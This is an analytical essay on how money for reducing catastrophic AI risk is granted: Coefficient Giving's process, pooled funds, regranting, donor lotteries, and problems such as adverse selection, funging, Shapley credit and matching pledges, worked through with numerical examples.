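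Very little of this money is aimed at catastrophic risk. The five priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and "security" covers topics such as self-driving cars and automated loan decisions. Cummings found no AI safety laboratory or technical alignment institute among the first recipients. Some recipients, such as the AI Now Institute and the Council on Foreign Relations, work on AI policy and might help bring about rules that reduce catastrophic risk as a side effect. A donor estimating how much money already goes to reducing catastrophic AI risk should leave out nearly all of the $500 million.

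## Who decides and who knows what: pooled funds and single-donor foundations

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple, give by far the most money to reduce catastrophic AI risk. They have given away more than $5 billion to many causes through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Staff at Coefficient Giving, which the couple co-founded and Tuna chairs, choose the grants.

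Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about ten times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its whole 2025 round. Some of these commitments cover several years. For example, Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Grantees will therefore probably receive less than $1 billion in 2026, though still far more than any pooled fund pays out.

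### How Coefficient Giving makes a grant

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) waited for applications. At Coefficient Giving, an investigator usually looks for grantees, although some programmes also run open calls. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator first talks to a possible grantee and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they are interested, a fuller investigation follows, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator asks what the group would do with grants of different sizes, which is the information an S-Process evaluator needs to draw a value curve. The investigator then sends a longer write-up to their manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within two weeks.

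Coefficient Giving then recommends the grant to whichever body holds the money, such as Good Ventures or a charity that manages a donor-advised fund (an account from which donors recommend gifts). That body does the legal checks and makes the final decision, but over 99.5% of the grants that leadership approved have gone ahead. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for individuals and American non-profits and 76 days for universities outside the United States. Afterwards the investigator commonly checks in every six months.

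Coefficient Giving's process has become faster, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him 12 days after their first conversation. A decision made that quickly relies heavily on the judgement of two people.

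Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, distinguished two ways for a donor to delegate. The donor can have staff look for projects and then judge each project personally, or can judge the staff and leave the projects to them. Good Ventures started near the first approach. In the early years it made the final call on every grant, as Open Philanthropy explained at the time. The organisation then moved towards the second, and Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, gives a rule from 2017 for how far senior staff had to agree with each programme officer:

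- Senior staff had to understand and support at least 50% of the officer's grantmaking.
- Up to 40% could be grants that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more.
- Up to 10% could go ahead on the officer's judgement alone, after basic checks.

The rule limited how much of an officer's portfolio could go against senior opinion, whereas the LTFF let one enthusiastic manager outweigh neutral colleagues on any application. The rule may have changed since, but some senior staff still have a small discretionary budget.

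### What the donors exclude and where the bar lies

Tuna and Moskovitz still decide which subjects they will fund. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and would not enter new causes by default. It said that it had made this decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that each new area took too much of its leaders' time and energy. Staff had been interested in research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures declined to fund it. By October 2025 it had reopened that subject and agreed to consider a wider range of AI policy work from the American right. A strong project in either area could therefore have been refused funding in 2024 and received it a year or so later, even if the project itself had not improved.

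Coefficient Giving does not seem to publish a numerical funding bar for AI, as it does for global health. Alexander Berger instead writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the last dollar in each area should do about as much good as the last dollar in any other, and that money should move if it doesn't. In practice, the staff have compared AI grants with each other. When the organisation resumed grants aimed at the long-term future after a pause in 2022, it judged that 40% to 70% of its grantmaking from the previous 18 months would have met its new, higher bar, with 55% as a reasonable single estimate, according to *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. These figures indicate how much stricter the bar had become, but not how much risk a dollar at the bar would prevent.

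Berger now wants staff to think less about the marginal dollar. He writes that many of the best grants were far above the bar but were possible only because someone had recruited a founder or helped create the grantee. In March he warned that this slower work might keep AI giving from rising dramatically in 2026. By August his organisation was committing more in a month than it had in all of 2025. He adds that some of the most important grantees did not look important at first. In 2019 his organisation gave $250,000 to what became MATS, then a side project run by students. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100.

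### What changed when other donors could join

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and began turning its programmes into funds that several donors can join. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). They gave more than $200 million in 2025, out of a total of just over $1 billion, so Tuna and Moskovitz still provided roughly four-fifths through Good Ventures. The organisation is therefore still a single-donor foundation in the sense that it has one main donor, although parts of it now work like pooled funds.

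A new donor can give only to Coefficient Giving's AI fund. Coefficient Giving accepts that its spending across causes may then differ from what its staff would choose. The donor benefits from the staff's research and judgement but gets no seat on the board. *Our Structure*, published by Coefficient Giving, lists the board members as Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

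Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist and critic of large-scale philanthropy, thinks such intermediaries solve a problem for the newly rich. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he says they want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a huge staff, but can usually manage only two of these. Giving large sums to an organisation that already has a staff lets them do all three. In the same debate, Berger says he expects well under half of the new AI money to follow the advice of organisations like his. He has also written that working with more donors tempts an organisation to be more cautious.

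### Who can stop a grant, and what happens when someone changes their mind

| | Coefficient Giving | EA Funds' AI funds | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a grant | Senior staff, or the body that pays | Fund managers, or the host charity | Only the funder who would pay for it |
| What ties the managers to donors' wishes | The two main donors sit on the board | The fund's stated purpose, and donors' freedom to stop giving | Funders choose their evaluators and see the grants before committing |
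| Legal limits | It works through several bodies, which can support lobbying and companies | One charity is responsible for every grant | A non-profit and a company handle payments, or funders pay directly |
| Dependence on large donors | Good Ventures gave about 80% in 2025 | Open Philanthropy once supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money | Tallinn and Moskovitz were expected to give about 60% of the first round |
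| If it closes | Many grantees lose their largest funder | The managers decide where the balance goes | There is no common pot to divide |

Small donors have the least control. Someone who gave $500 to the LTFF could not stop a grant, and had no vote when its managers passed part of the balance to a new team. Tuna and Moskovitz can stop grants and have a say in such transfers through their board and their money. But a fund with thousands of small donors can survive losing any one of them, while the groups that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 could lose most of their income because two people changed their minds. SFF is even more exposed, since all its money comes from Jaan Tallinn. Staff at Open Philanthropy described the field's heavy reliance on one funder as a structural risk.

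The wealth behind the big funders could also shrink. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One of them reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

Conflicts of interest take a different form when the donors are investors. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Good Ventures had given $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. The couple own no stake in OpenAI. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they moved their Anthropic stake, valued at about $500 million in mid-November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle early that year, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This stops them from profiting personally when they fund research or lobbying that affects Anthropic, but their philanthropy still has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so some of the incentive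 remains. Coefficient Giving also makes investments. In October 2026 it promised a malaria charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), so at least some of the gains will pay for mosquito nets if those companies succeed.

Lightcone Commons charges a fee of up to 5% on top of grants. Coefficient Giving lists no fee in the descriptions of its process and structure, so an outside donor would have to ask who pays for the staff.

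### What a permanent staff can do that visiting evaluators cannot

Before criticising the 2026 SFF round, Zach Stein-Perlman compared foundations with the S-Process in general terms in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*. The post lists advantages of foundations that an S-Process would need to match, but it doesn't settle which is better.

A foundation can move quickly, make unusual pledges, and keep both a grant and the reasons for it private. On Lightcone Commons, participating funders can read all the applications, so a group with sensitive plans must trust many readers. Evaluators can limit who sees their comments, which helps keep references about an applicant private but doesn't hide the application.

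A foundation can also steer grantees by offering money on condition that they do or avoid something, and they know that the foundation will still be there next year. An S-Process evaluator can tell a grantee what they would like to see, but Stein-Perlman thinks the grantee will give this little weight because nobody knows how much influence the evaluator has or will have later.

A commenter added that foundation staff can commission projects they think should exist by finding people to do them and promising funding. This is hard for a Recommender who has been hired for three months and cannot commit anyone's money. Another commenter had tried to commission projects in reproductive genetics without such backing. Each project took days, and more often weeks or months, of work that could easily be wasted because no funder had promised to pay up to a set amount. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind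 makes roughly that promise to founders.

Foundations have a less clear-cut advantage in institutional memory. At a foundation, one person can follow each grantee for years, whereas Stein-Perlman wrote that SFF had no institutional knowledge. A reply called this an overstatement because 3 to 6 of the 6 to 12 Recommenders usually return, and the paid staff and the 30 to 40 Speculators stay on between rounds. Foundations lose people too. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left in 2025, and Berger says that rebuilding a research team in this area may be a priority. Oliver Habryka believes Lightcone Commons can retain knowledge much better than Coefficient Giving, but concedes that this is "pretty unproven". Its evaluators will at least be able to read colleagues' comments from earlier rounds.

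Habryka's main argument is about honesty. He says that everyone at a foundation shares a reputation with the donor, so the staff have reason to present a united front and can easily form a "mutual reputation protection alliance". In the S-Process, evaluators with different worldviews criticise each other's recommendations, and the funder can read the arguments. Stein-Perlman doubts that this protects funders from being misled, because evaluators who compete for a funder's money have even more reason to say what the funder wants to hear, and they probably find it harder to forget that they are competing.

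Coefficient Giving's structure partly supports Habryka's view. Tuna says she came to feel the urgency of AI risk partly by trusting the colleagues closest to it, so if they shared a mistake, it could easily reach her unchallenged. The staff who evaluate the organisation's impact typically work for a separate non-profit, but three of its four board members, including Berger, also sit on the board of the company that employs the grantmakers. However, Toner describes cases where a colleague had the job of questioning a proposed grant intensively, so the staff did sometimes organise disagreement. Habryka also has an interest in the answer, since he runs a competing platform and Open Philanthropy had cut funding for his organisation.

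S-Process evaluators also have reasons to be gentle, because they come largely from one social circle and may need each other's support when their own organisations apply. However, the funder can watch them argue, which is an advantage for a donor with ten hours to spend on it but not for one who will only read the final list.

### Adverse selection

A pooled fund that considers applications after a much larger funder has seen them faces adverse selection, because the projects still looking for money are disproportionately ones the larger funder turned down.

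Suppose 100 projects apply to a large foundation, and half are good. The foundation funds 80% of the good ones and mistakenly funds 20% of the bad ones. It rejects 10 good projects and 40 bad ones, so if the rejected projects then apply to a smaller fund, only 20% of them are good. If the fund's managers assume that half are good, they will fund too many weak projects, even if they evaluate applications as carefully as the foundation does.

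The effect is weaker when the foundation rejects projects for reasons other than quality. Suppose 40 of the 100 projects, half of them good, fall outside its scope. If it judges the other 60 as before, the smaller fund sees 26 good projects and 44 bad ones, so 37% are good. Foundations often reject AI safety projects for reasons other than quality. Coefficient Giving says it will keep refusing even good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, and that staff time is the main limit on its work. Its refusal of a $40,000 project may only mean that the project was too small to justify an investigator's time.

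Small funders therefore need to find out why others said no. Shared applications and candid references make this easier. But if every funder treats the first refusal as decisive, one investigator's mistake can end a good project, and the field loses most of the benefit of having several funders.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having many funders creates the opposite danger, the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project can get funded because just one funder is optimistic about it. One enthusiastic evaluator is likewise enough in the S-Process.

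We can also calculate the downside of guarding against it. Suppose a field has ten funders who judge independently. Each has a 10% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, and a 20% chance of seeing the merit of an unusual good project that most people overlook.

| Rule | Chance the harmful project gets money | Chance the unusual good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| A single foundation decides | 10% | 20% |
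| Any one of ten funders is enough | 65% | 89% |
| Two of the ten must agree | 26% | 62% |
| Three of the ten must agree | 7% | 32% |

Compared with requiring two supporters, letting any single funder go ahead raises an unusual good project's chance of funding by 27 percentage points and a harmful project's by 39. It is therefore worth doing only if the total benefit of the unusual good projects is at least 1.4 times the total harm of the harmful ones. That seems likely for most grants in this field, because projects that fail usually achieve nothing rather than cause harm. It is less obvious for work that could speed up AI progress or spread dangerous biological knowledge.

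Requiring three supporters does better than a single foundation on both counts, which supports having many judges as well as a veto. But this advantage depends on the judges making independent mistakes. Ten funders who read the same blogs and trust the same three advisers may behave more like two or three independent ones.

A foundation escapes the curse only if nobody else will fund what it rejects. Its own mistakes are also larger. Stein-Perlman mentions the curse as a possible point in favour of foundations, but adds that funding the best projects according to several perspectives generally seems good, and that bureaucracies tend to be conservative and hold a single viewpoint. Funders on Lightcone Commons have no veto, but they can protect against the curse by talking to each other. Before paying for a project that others have avoided, a funder can ask them whether they thought it useless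 or dangerous.

### Regranting

Regranting uses neither a committee nor a staff hierarchy. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 totaling about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. Regrantors can fund someone within days because nobody has to arrange a meeting, and they can act on what they know about a person even if it would be hard to prove to a committee.

Regrantors also have no one to stop them, so a platform with many of them is fully exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Small budgets limit the damage, and Manifund makes its grants public, so others can object and donors can judge each regrantor by their record. When four regrantors separately gave to Lightcone Infrastructure, donors learned more than they would have from one large grant, provided the four weren't copying each other.

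Regrantors can also look for people to do missing projects, as a foundation can, but a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that regrantors' budgets are often too small for this, especially in biology, where a project may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Someone also still has to evaluate the projects. Coefficient Giving regrants on a large scale when there is a particular case for it, but Berger doubts that moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's saves much.

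### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery solves a different problem: a small gift doesn't justify the effort of careful research. Fifty people might each put $2,000 into a $100,000 pool. A random draw, with chances proportional to contributions, picks one of them to decide where the whole sum goes. Each donor has a 2% chance of directing $100,000, so on average each still directs $2,000.

A donor lottery makes research more valuable for the winner. Suppose 40 hours of work would let a donor find a project that does 20% more good per dollar. For a $2,000 gift, that is like adding $400, or $10 for each hour. For the $100,000 pool that the winner allocates, it is like adding $20,000, or $500 an hour. If all fifty donors researched their own gifts, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, while in a lottery only the winner needs to spend the 40 hours.

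The argument assumes that $100,000 given in one place does about as much good per dollar as fifty gifts of $2,000 spread across several. That is reasonable in a field that receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the winner can also split the money. The argument also assumes that the winner researches where to give. A busy winner can pass the money to a fund, which is about what a small donor would have done without the lottery.

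The other 49 donors may dislike the winner's choice. They have not lost any influence on average, but that matters little to someone who wants to support a particular group every year. Their knowledge also goes unused unless the winner asks for it. A charity normally holds the pool, so the winner can usually give only to projects that the charity can legally support.

### When a well-informed donor should give directly

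The best reason to give directly is that the donor knows something the funds don't. A researcher who has worked with an applicant for two years knows more about that person's judgement than an evaluator who has half an hour and a reference. This advantage is usually narrow, so it justifies a gift to one former colleague but gives the donor little reason to choose a portfolio of think tanks themselves.

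Some recipients also need money from individuals. Astral Codex Ten notes that large donors cover most of the obvious projects, but that some partisan organisations, and especially political candidates, cannot take certain kinds of institutional money. The post does not list them, so donors have to do their own research, and such gifts may not qualify for tax relief. Individuals can also consider projects that a major donor excludes for its own reasons, because adverse selection is weaker there.

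Saving fees is rarely a good enough reason for donors to choose projects themselves. A donor who does so on Lightcone Commons avoids the 2% evaluator fee but still pays the platform's 3%. Habryka estimates that choosing personally takes about 40 hours more than finding an evaluator to trust. That saves $20,000 on a $1 million donation, or $500 an hour, but only $50 an hour on $100,000. It makes sense only if the donor's choices are at least as good as the evaluator's.

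A direct donor should also ask who has already turned the project down, since giving alone exposes them to both adverse selection and the unilateralist's curse. Two or three frank conversations may reveal a serious objection, or that nobody else had looked at the project. Zvi suggests doing more research when the sum matters more to the donor, but would rather people gave a modest amount with little checking than gave nothing because of the research required.

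## What other funders would have paid for, now and later

Besides asking who has turned a project down, a donor should ask who is about to fund it. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for the project anyway, the donor's gift in effect pays for whatever that funder does with the money it keeps. Grantmakers call this funging.

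### How much a gift displaces

Suppose a safety group needs $100,000, and a donor thinks there is a 70% chance that a large foundation would pay if the donor did not. The foundation's next-best project is half as good per dollar. There is then a 30% chance that the gift makes the project possible, and a 70% chance that it only frees the foundation's money for its next-best project. The gift's expected value is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, or 65% of the project's value. The donor would do better to fund a project that is only 70% as good but that nobody else would fund.

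In general, if another funder would have paid with probability p, and its next-best project is r times as good, the gift achieves (1 − p) + p × r of the project's value. When r is 1, funging doesn't reduce the gift's value, because the foundation's alternative is just as good. When the donor thinks the alternative is harmful, r is negative. At r = −0.5, the gift in the example achieves −5% of the project's value, so paying for an excellent project would do slight harm. Funging therefore matters most to donors who give because they distrust the foundation's judgement, and least to those who share it.

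In AI safety, the other funder is usually Good Ventures. According to Zach Stein-Perlman's post *SFF is very suboptimal*, Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects it doesn't fund. Stein-Perlman thinks the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators pay too little attention to this and to how long an applicant's money will last, partly because their software doesn't make either obvious.

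It can be hard to tell what a gift displaced, even afterwards. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes a campaign with a $6 million goal. By January, MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million from individual donors and expected another $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which left it about $2.8 million short. An anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million to complete the goal. If that donor was filling the gap, an extra $100,000 from small donors in December would have reduced the January gift by $100,000.

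Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million soon afterwards, and the institute's reserves roughly tripled. An organisation can carry a surplus from one year to the next, so a grant can also reduce what other funders give in later years. A funder that looks at MIRI's reserves in 2027 will probably offer less than it would have if those reserves were smaller.

### The waiting game

Funders who understand funging have a reason to hold back. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each pay for the same project alone. If either learns that the other plans to pay, they can spend their own money elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

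Suppose two donors have $100,000 each, and both value the same $100,000 project at 10 units of value per dollar. Each also has a second choice, worth 6 per dollar to that donor but only 2 to the other.

| What happens | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays for the project | 12 | 16 |
| Bob pays for the project | 16 | 12 |
| Each pays half | 14 | 14 |
| Neither pays | 8 | 8 |

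Each funder would rather the other paid, but would pay rather than lose the project. Suppose they decide without talking and split the bill if both offer. The only stable strategy they can both follow is to offer with probability two-thirds. Neither then offers one time in nine, so a project that both rank first gets nothing. On average each gets about 13.3, less than the 14 from an agreed split.

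The game depends on Alice and Bob disagreeing about second choices. If Alice valued Bob's second choice as much as her own, she wouldn't mind which of them paid. One reader of GiveWell's post suggested that donors with similar values should pool what they know, let one of them fund the project, and choose the next-best project together.

GiveWell's answer to the dilemma was that donors should be honest and each pay half, but it found this harder to apply to a real case. It thought that SCI, which treats parasitic worm infections, should raise at most $6.3 million. A donor who planned to give SCI $1 million thought the limit should be $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift toward its own limit and steered its other donors accordingly, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million and the donor would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end, SCI would have had $7.3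 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, so the donor lost only half of the gift's effect by being honest.

The problem is different when one large funder faces thousands of small donors and cannot negotiate with each of them. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three rules for the large funder, and the economist S. Nageeb Ali discussed a fourth with GiveWell the following year. The table applies them to a charity that needs $10 million and whose small donors give $3 million.

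| Large funder's rule | It gives | Charity receives | Effect of one more dollar from a small donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap is left | $7M | $10M | Nothing |
| Match small donors one to one | $3M | $6M | $2 more |
| Pay a fixed half of the need | $5M | $8M | $1 more |
| Pay half, then half of what is still missing | $6M | $9M | $0.50 more |

Filling a charity's funding gap gives it the most money this year, but it means small donors' contributions make no difference. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), people in economic experiments take some time to notice when their contributions make no difference, and then stop contributing. So a large funder could fill gaps for a year or two before other donors visibly start to leave.

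For 2015 GiveWell set Good Ventures' share at half of the recommended charities' funding needs that suited individual donors, or $44.4 million. That total included $24.9 million to cover the charities' most urgent needs in full. GiveWell chose 50% largely because it didn't want to base the figure on what individuals were likely to give. In the essay series *GiveWell*, Hoffman argued that Good Ventures was so much larger than the other donors that its fair share was well above half. Good Ventures abandoned the rule in 2016 and has since set its own budget for these charities, regardless of the size of their funding gaps.

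Hoffman's objection leads naturally to the rule on Lightcone Commons, which splits each bill in proportion to budgets. The platform also makes funders commit together, but only after they have seen each other's plans. This avoids the main weakness of simultaneous commitment, where funders who cannot communicate may all pay or all stay away. Ali preferred the large funder to move first, because small donors then know how much is left to fund. That works better for the public, who will never join a platform.

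### Dividing the credit

Some projects need every one of their funders. Suppose two funders each pay half the cost of a project that does 10 units of good, and half the money would achieve nothing. If either withdrew, the project would fail, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10 units. If both report this to their donors, together they will claim 20 units of good from a project that did 10.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the credit so that the shares always add up to the total. Imagine the funders joining one at a time, and record how much the total rises as each one joins. The Shapley value is a funder's average contribution over every possible order of joining. With two funders, the first adds nothing and the second adds 10. Each comes second in half the orders, so each gets 5. For any number of contributors the formula is:

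```
Shapley value of i = the sum, over every group S that excludes i, of

    [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ]  ×  [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

n = number of contributors, s = number in S, V = value a group achieves
```

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The second is the value i adds by joining them.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that donors should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A joint project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units, while two separate projects cost $1,000 and produce 10 units each. If both donors maximise counterfactual impact, each counts all 15 units of the joint project as their own impact, so they choose it even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. The joint project gives each donor a Shapley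 value of only 7.5, so donors who maximise Shapley values choose the separate projects.

Counterfactual impact can also give people too little credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, since the other would have invented it anyway. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between them.

But Shapley values can mislead a donor who is deciding what to fund next. In the example of the gift that achieved 65% of a project's value, the donor alone would have produced 1 unit, and the foundation alone an expected 0.85. Together they produce 1.5, because the foundation moves on to its next-best project. The donor adds 1 unit by joining first or 0.65 by joining second, so the donor's Shapley value is the average, 0.825. That makes the gift look better than funding a neglected project worth 0.7. But if the donor funds the neglected project,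 the total is 0.85 + 0.7 = 1.55, which is more than the 1.5 produced with the gift.

Counterfactual impact gives the right answer here because the foundation's behaviour is already settled. The same is true in Sempere's example if Bob has already paid his half, since Alice can then add 15 units by completing the joint project. A careful user of Shapley values would treat Bob's payment as fixed and reach the same conclusion. Shapley values are more useful when funders are still planning together or are dividing credit afterwards.

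Each contributor's share of the credit also depends on who is counted as a contributor. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million on vaccination, and a small charity that spends $100,000 on reminders and so gets another 500,000 people vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity is credited with 250,000 of those people, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity is credited with only about 45,000, at $2.20 each, even though the work and its results are the same. There is no agreed list of contributors to a safer AI industry, so a fund could make its grants look several times better or worse by changing the list.

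### Matching pledges

A matching pledge makes one funder's gift depend on another's, which is meant to stop funders from waiting for each other to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $8.83 million as pledges in its 2025 round, plus $0.88 million that its Speculators had already awarded subject to the same matching conditions. The $8.83 million was spread over 29 organisations, but MIRI, PIBBSS, Palisade Research and FAR AI accounted for 46% of it.

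Applicants propose how much they want upfront as an ordinary grant, the target for outside donations, the deadline and the matching rate. A low rate, such as $0.25 for each outside dollar, makes the pledge harder to claim, but the algorithm rewards it more.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the algorithm first runs the round as if there were no pledges. It then uses the evaluators' curves to value each organisation's grant, first alone and then together with the outside money the pledge should bring in, allowing for the chance that the organisation won't claim it all. The second value divided by the first is the organisation's "leverage multiplier". The algorithm multiplies every evaluator's curve for that organisation by this number and runs the round again.

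Suppose an organisation would get a $100,000 grant without matching. That money is worth 8 units per dollar, and the next $100,000 is worth 6. At a matching rate of 1, the organisation must raise $100,000 from outside to claim the pledge. The grant alone is worth 800,000 units, and the grant plus the outside money is worth 1.4 million, so the multiplier is 1.75. If an evaluator values the organisation's next dollar at 4 units, the multiplier raises that to 7 when the organisation competes for funding.

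This is right only if the pledge caused all the outside gifts and none of that money would otherwise have gone to other safety projects. Suppose instead that $50,000 of the gifts would have come anyway, $30,000 would have gone to other safety projects worth 5 units per dollar, and $20,000 is new to the field. The new money adds 120,000 units and the diverted money adds 30,000, so the pledge adds 150,000 units instead of 600,000, and the right multiplier is about 1.19.

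The fund's description of the calculation doesn't mention a correction for gifts that would have come anyway, and its rules let such gifts count. A gift counts if it arrives between the announcement and the deadline, even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or never heard of the pledge. Foundation grants count too, though gifts from Tallinn or from bodies he funds do not. An organisation expecting a $400,000 foundation grant that autumn could therefore choose a rate of 0.25, claim $100,000 without approaching any new donors, and still get the boost.

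In 2025 the 29 organisations with pledges averaged about $577,000, while the other 59 entries on the list averaged about $298,000. The boost probably explains some of this gap, but larger organisations were also more likely to want a pledge because they have fundraisers and regular donors.

If Tallinn would otherwise keep the money, an outside donor's gift does cause him to give more now, but he might have given that money away later. If he would have given it to something 80% as good, each matched dollar adds only 20 cents' worth of good on top of the donor's own dollar. The Anthropic programme that Olson describes, which matched early employees' donations at three to one, probably added much more, because that money would otherwise have stayed with the company's shareholders.

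MIRI's campaign is mixed evidence on whether pledges attract gifts. It raised about $515,000 before 25 December and about $1.29 million from then on, including $582,000 on the last day of the year. Donors may have rushed to secure the match, as MIRI believes, but many people give in late December anyway for tax reasons. On Christmas Eve the campaign had raised less than a third of what it needed to claim the whole pledge, so donors had good reason to think each dollar would bring in another. By MIRI's final count, the campaign ended about $200,000 above the matching limit, so no donor who gave less than that changed what Tallinn paid.

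Ali told GiveWell that economists haven't settled whether matching makes people give more overall or leads some to halve their gift and let the match supply the rest. He also thought matching was a poor strategy for Good Ventures, because other people's choices would determine where its money went. Tallinn partly wants that, as the programme's stated aims include deferring to other donors on how much an organisation should receive. Another aim is to make organisations less dependent on the fund. MIRI's 195 new donors, who supplied 38% of the money individuals gave, help with this even if the match didn't make people give more overall.

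Evaluators find it hard to express any of this. An evaluator's curve describes how much good a dollar does at an organisation. Judging a pledge also requires an estimate of where the outside dollars would have gone, which the evaluator usually knows little about. Two evaluators could agree about an organisation's work but disagree completely about what its donors would otherwise fund, yet the same multiplier scales both their curves. Stein-Perlman suspects that the curves misrepresented what several, and perhaps all, of the 2026 Recommenders thought about pledges, and thinks applicants couldn't really predict how accepting a pledge would affect their grant.

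### Money now or money later

A gift today can also displace money from people who haven't started giving, or prepare the way for it. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff forecast $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving from AI wealth. The lower end is 10% of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, a figure that Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* attributes to Ransohoff.

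The 10% is the weakest part of the estimate. One participant in Asterisk's debate pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, though he thought the forecast could also be far too low. At those rates, $370 billion would yield $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. If 1% of that went to catastrophic AI risk, it would add $37 million to $56 million a year, roughly one to one and a half times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives.

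Ransohoff expects much of the early money to be spent on making the transition to advanced AI go well, and argues that good organisations will then be scarcer than money. Organisations take years to build, so the 12 to 18 months after the forecast are especially important. The Transformative AI Fund focuses on first grants for the same reason.

The argument can hold even when the first grant achieves nothing directly. Suppose $250,000 has a one-in-five chance of producing an organisation that can later use $5 million at 7 units per dollar, when the funding bar has fallen to 5. Funding that organisation would produce 10 million more units than the later donors' alternatives. One-fifth of that is 2 million units, or 8 for each dollar of the original grant. The early grant is worth much less if someone else would have started a similar organisation anyway. The argument also doesn't apply to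 a gift that adds to the reserves of an established group. If new donors would support that group in 2028, today's gift mostly saves them money.

For a donor choosing between giving and saving, the main uncertainty is how far the bar will fall. Suppose a dollar granted today does 10 units of good. If the donor saves it for two years at 7%, it becomes $1.14, and better information lets the donor get 20% more good from each dollar. The saved money then does 13.7 units of good if the bar stays where it is, or 6.9 if new money halves the bar. Saving is therefore better unless the chance of the bar halving is above about 54%. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the money becomes useless, because a catastrophe has happened or the important decisions have been made, giving now is better once the chance of the bar halving exceeds about 20%.

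In its 2015 post, GiveWell argued that Good Ventures should wait, spending only about 5% of its capital a year while its staff were still learning which causes and grants were good. That rate would keep the fortune roughly constant, because the investments might also earn about 5% after inflation. Spending would rise as the staff got better at finding good grants. They would still make some early grants in unfamiliar fields, judged less strictly, because they expected to learn from them.

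A new donor to AI safety could copy this approach, but the case for it is weaker there. Good Ventures expected to spend its money over decades, whereas an AI catastrophe may happen sooner. It could also always fall back on cash transfers to very poor people, which it thought would remain a good use of very large sums, and AI safety has no comparable fallback.

Critics also doubt that organisations are scarce. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that AI wealth doesn't need a whole new infrastructure because the United States already has 1.8 million nonprofits, which handle roughly $600 billion in donations a year. This is a good point about job training or food banks, but few of those nonprofits could test a frontier model. The British Alignment Project is more relevant evidence. At first it could not pay for all its promising proposals, so money was still part of the problem for research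 that universities can do. A shortage of organisations is more plausible for policy groups and others that need a founder.

Caleb Parikh doubts that evaluator hours are the main bottleneck. He thinks the field most needs to get better at noticing important considerations that others underrate, and then acting on them decisively. If he is right, hiring more grantmakers and founding more organisations could just put more money into ideas that everyone already has. That would strengthen the case for spending later, but people rarely develop this kind of judgement without trying things and seeing what happens.

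### Whether the money has arrived

By early December 2026, the new wealth had led to more plans than grants for reducing AI risk. Many Anthropic employees, the most likely new donors, still cannot sell or give away most of their shares. Pollard reports that at least one of the company's co-founders was about to donate to a US government savings scheme for children.

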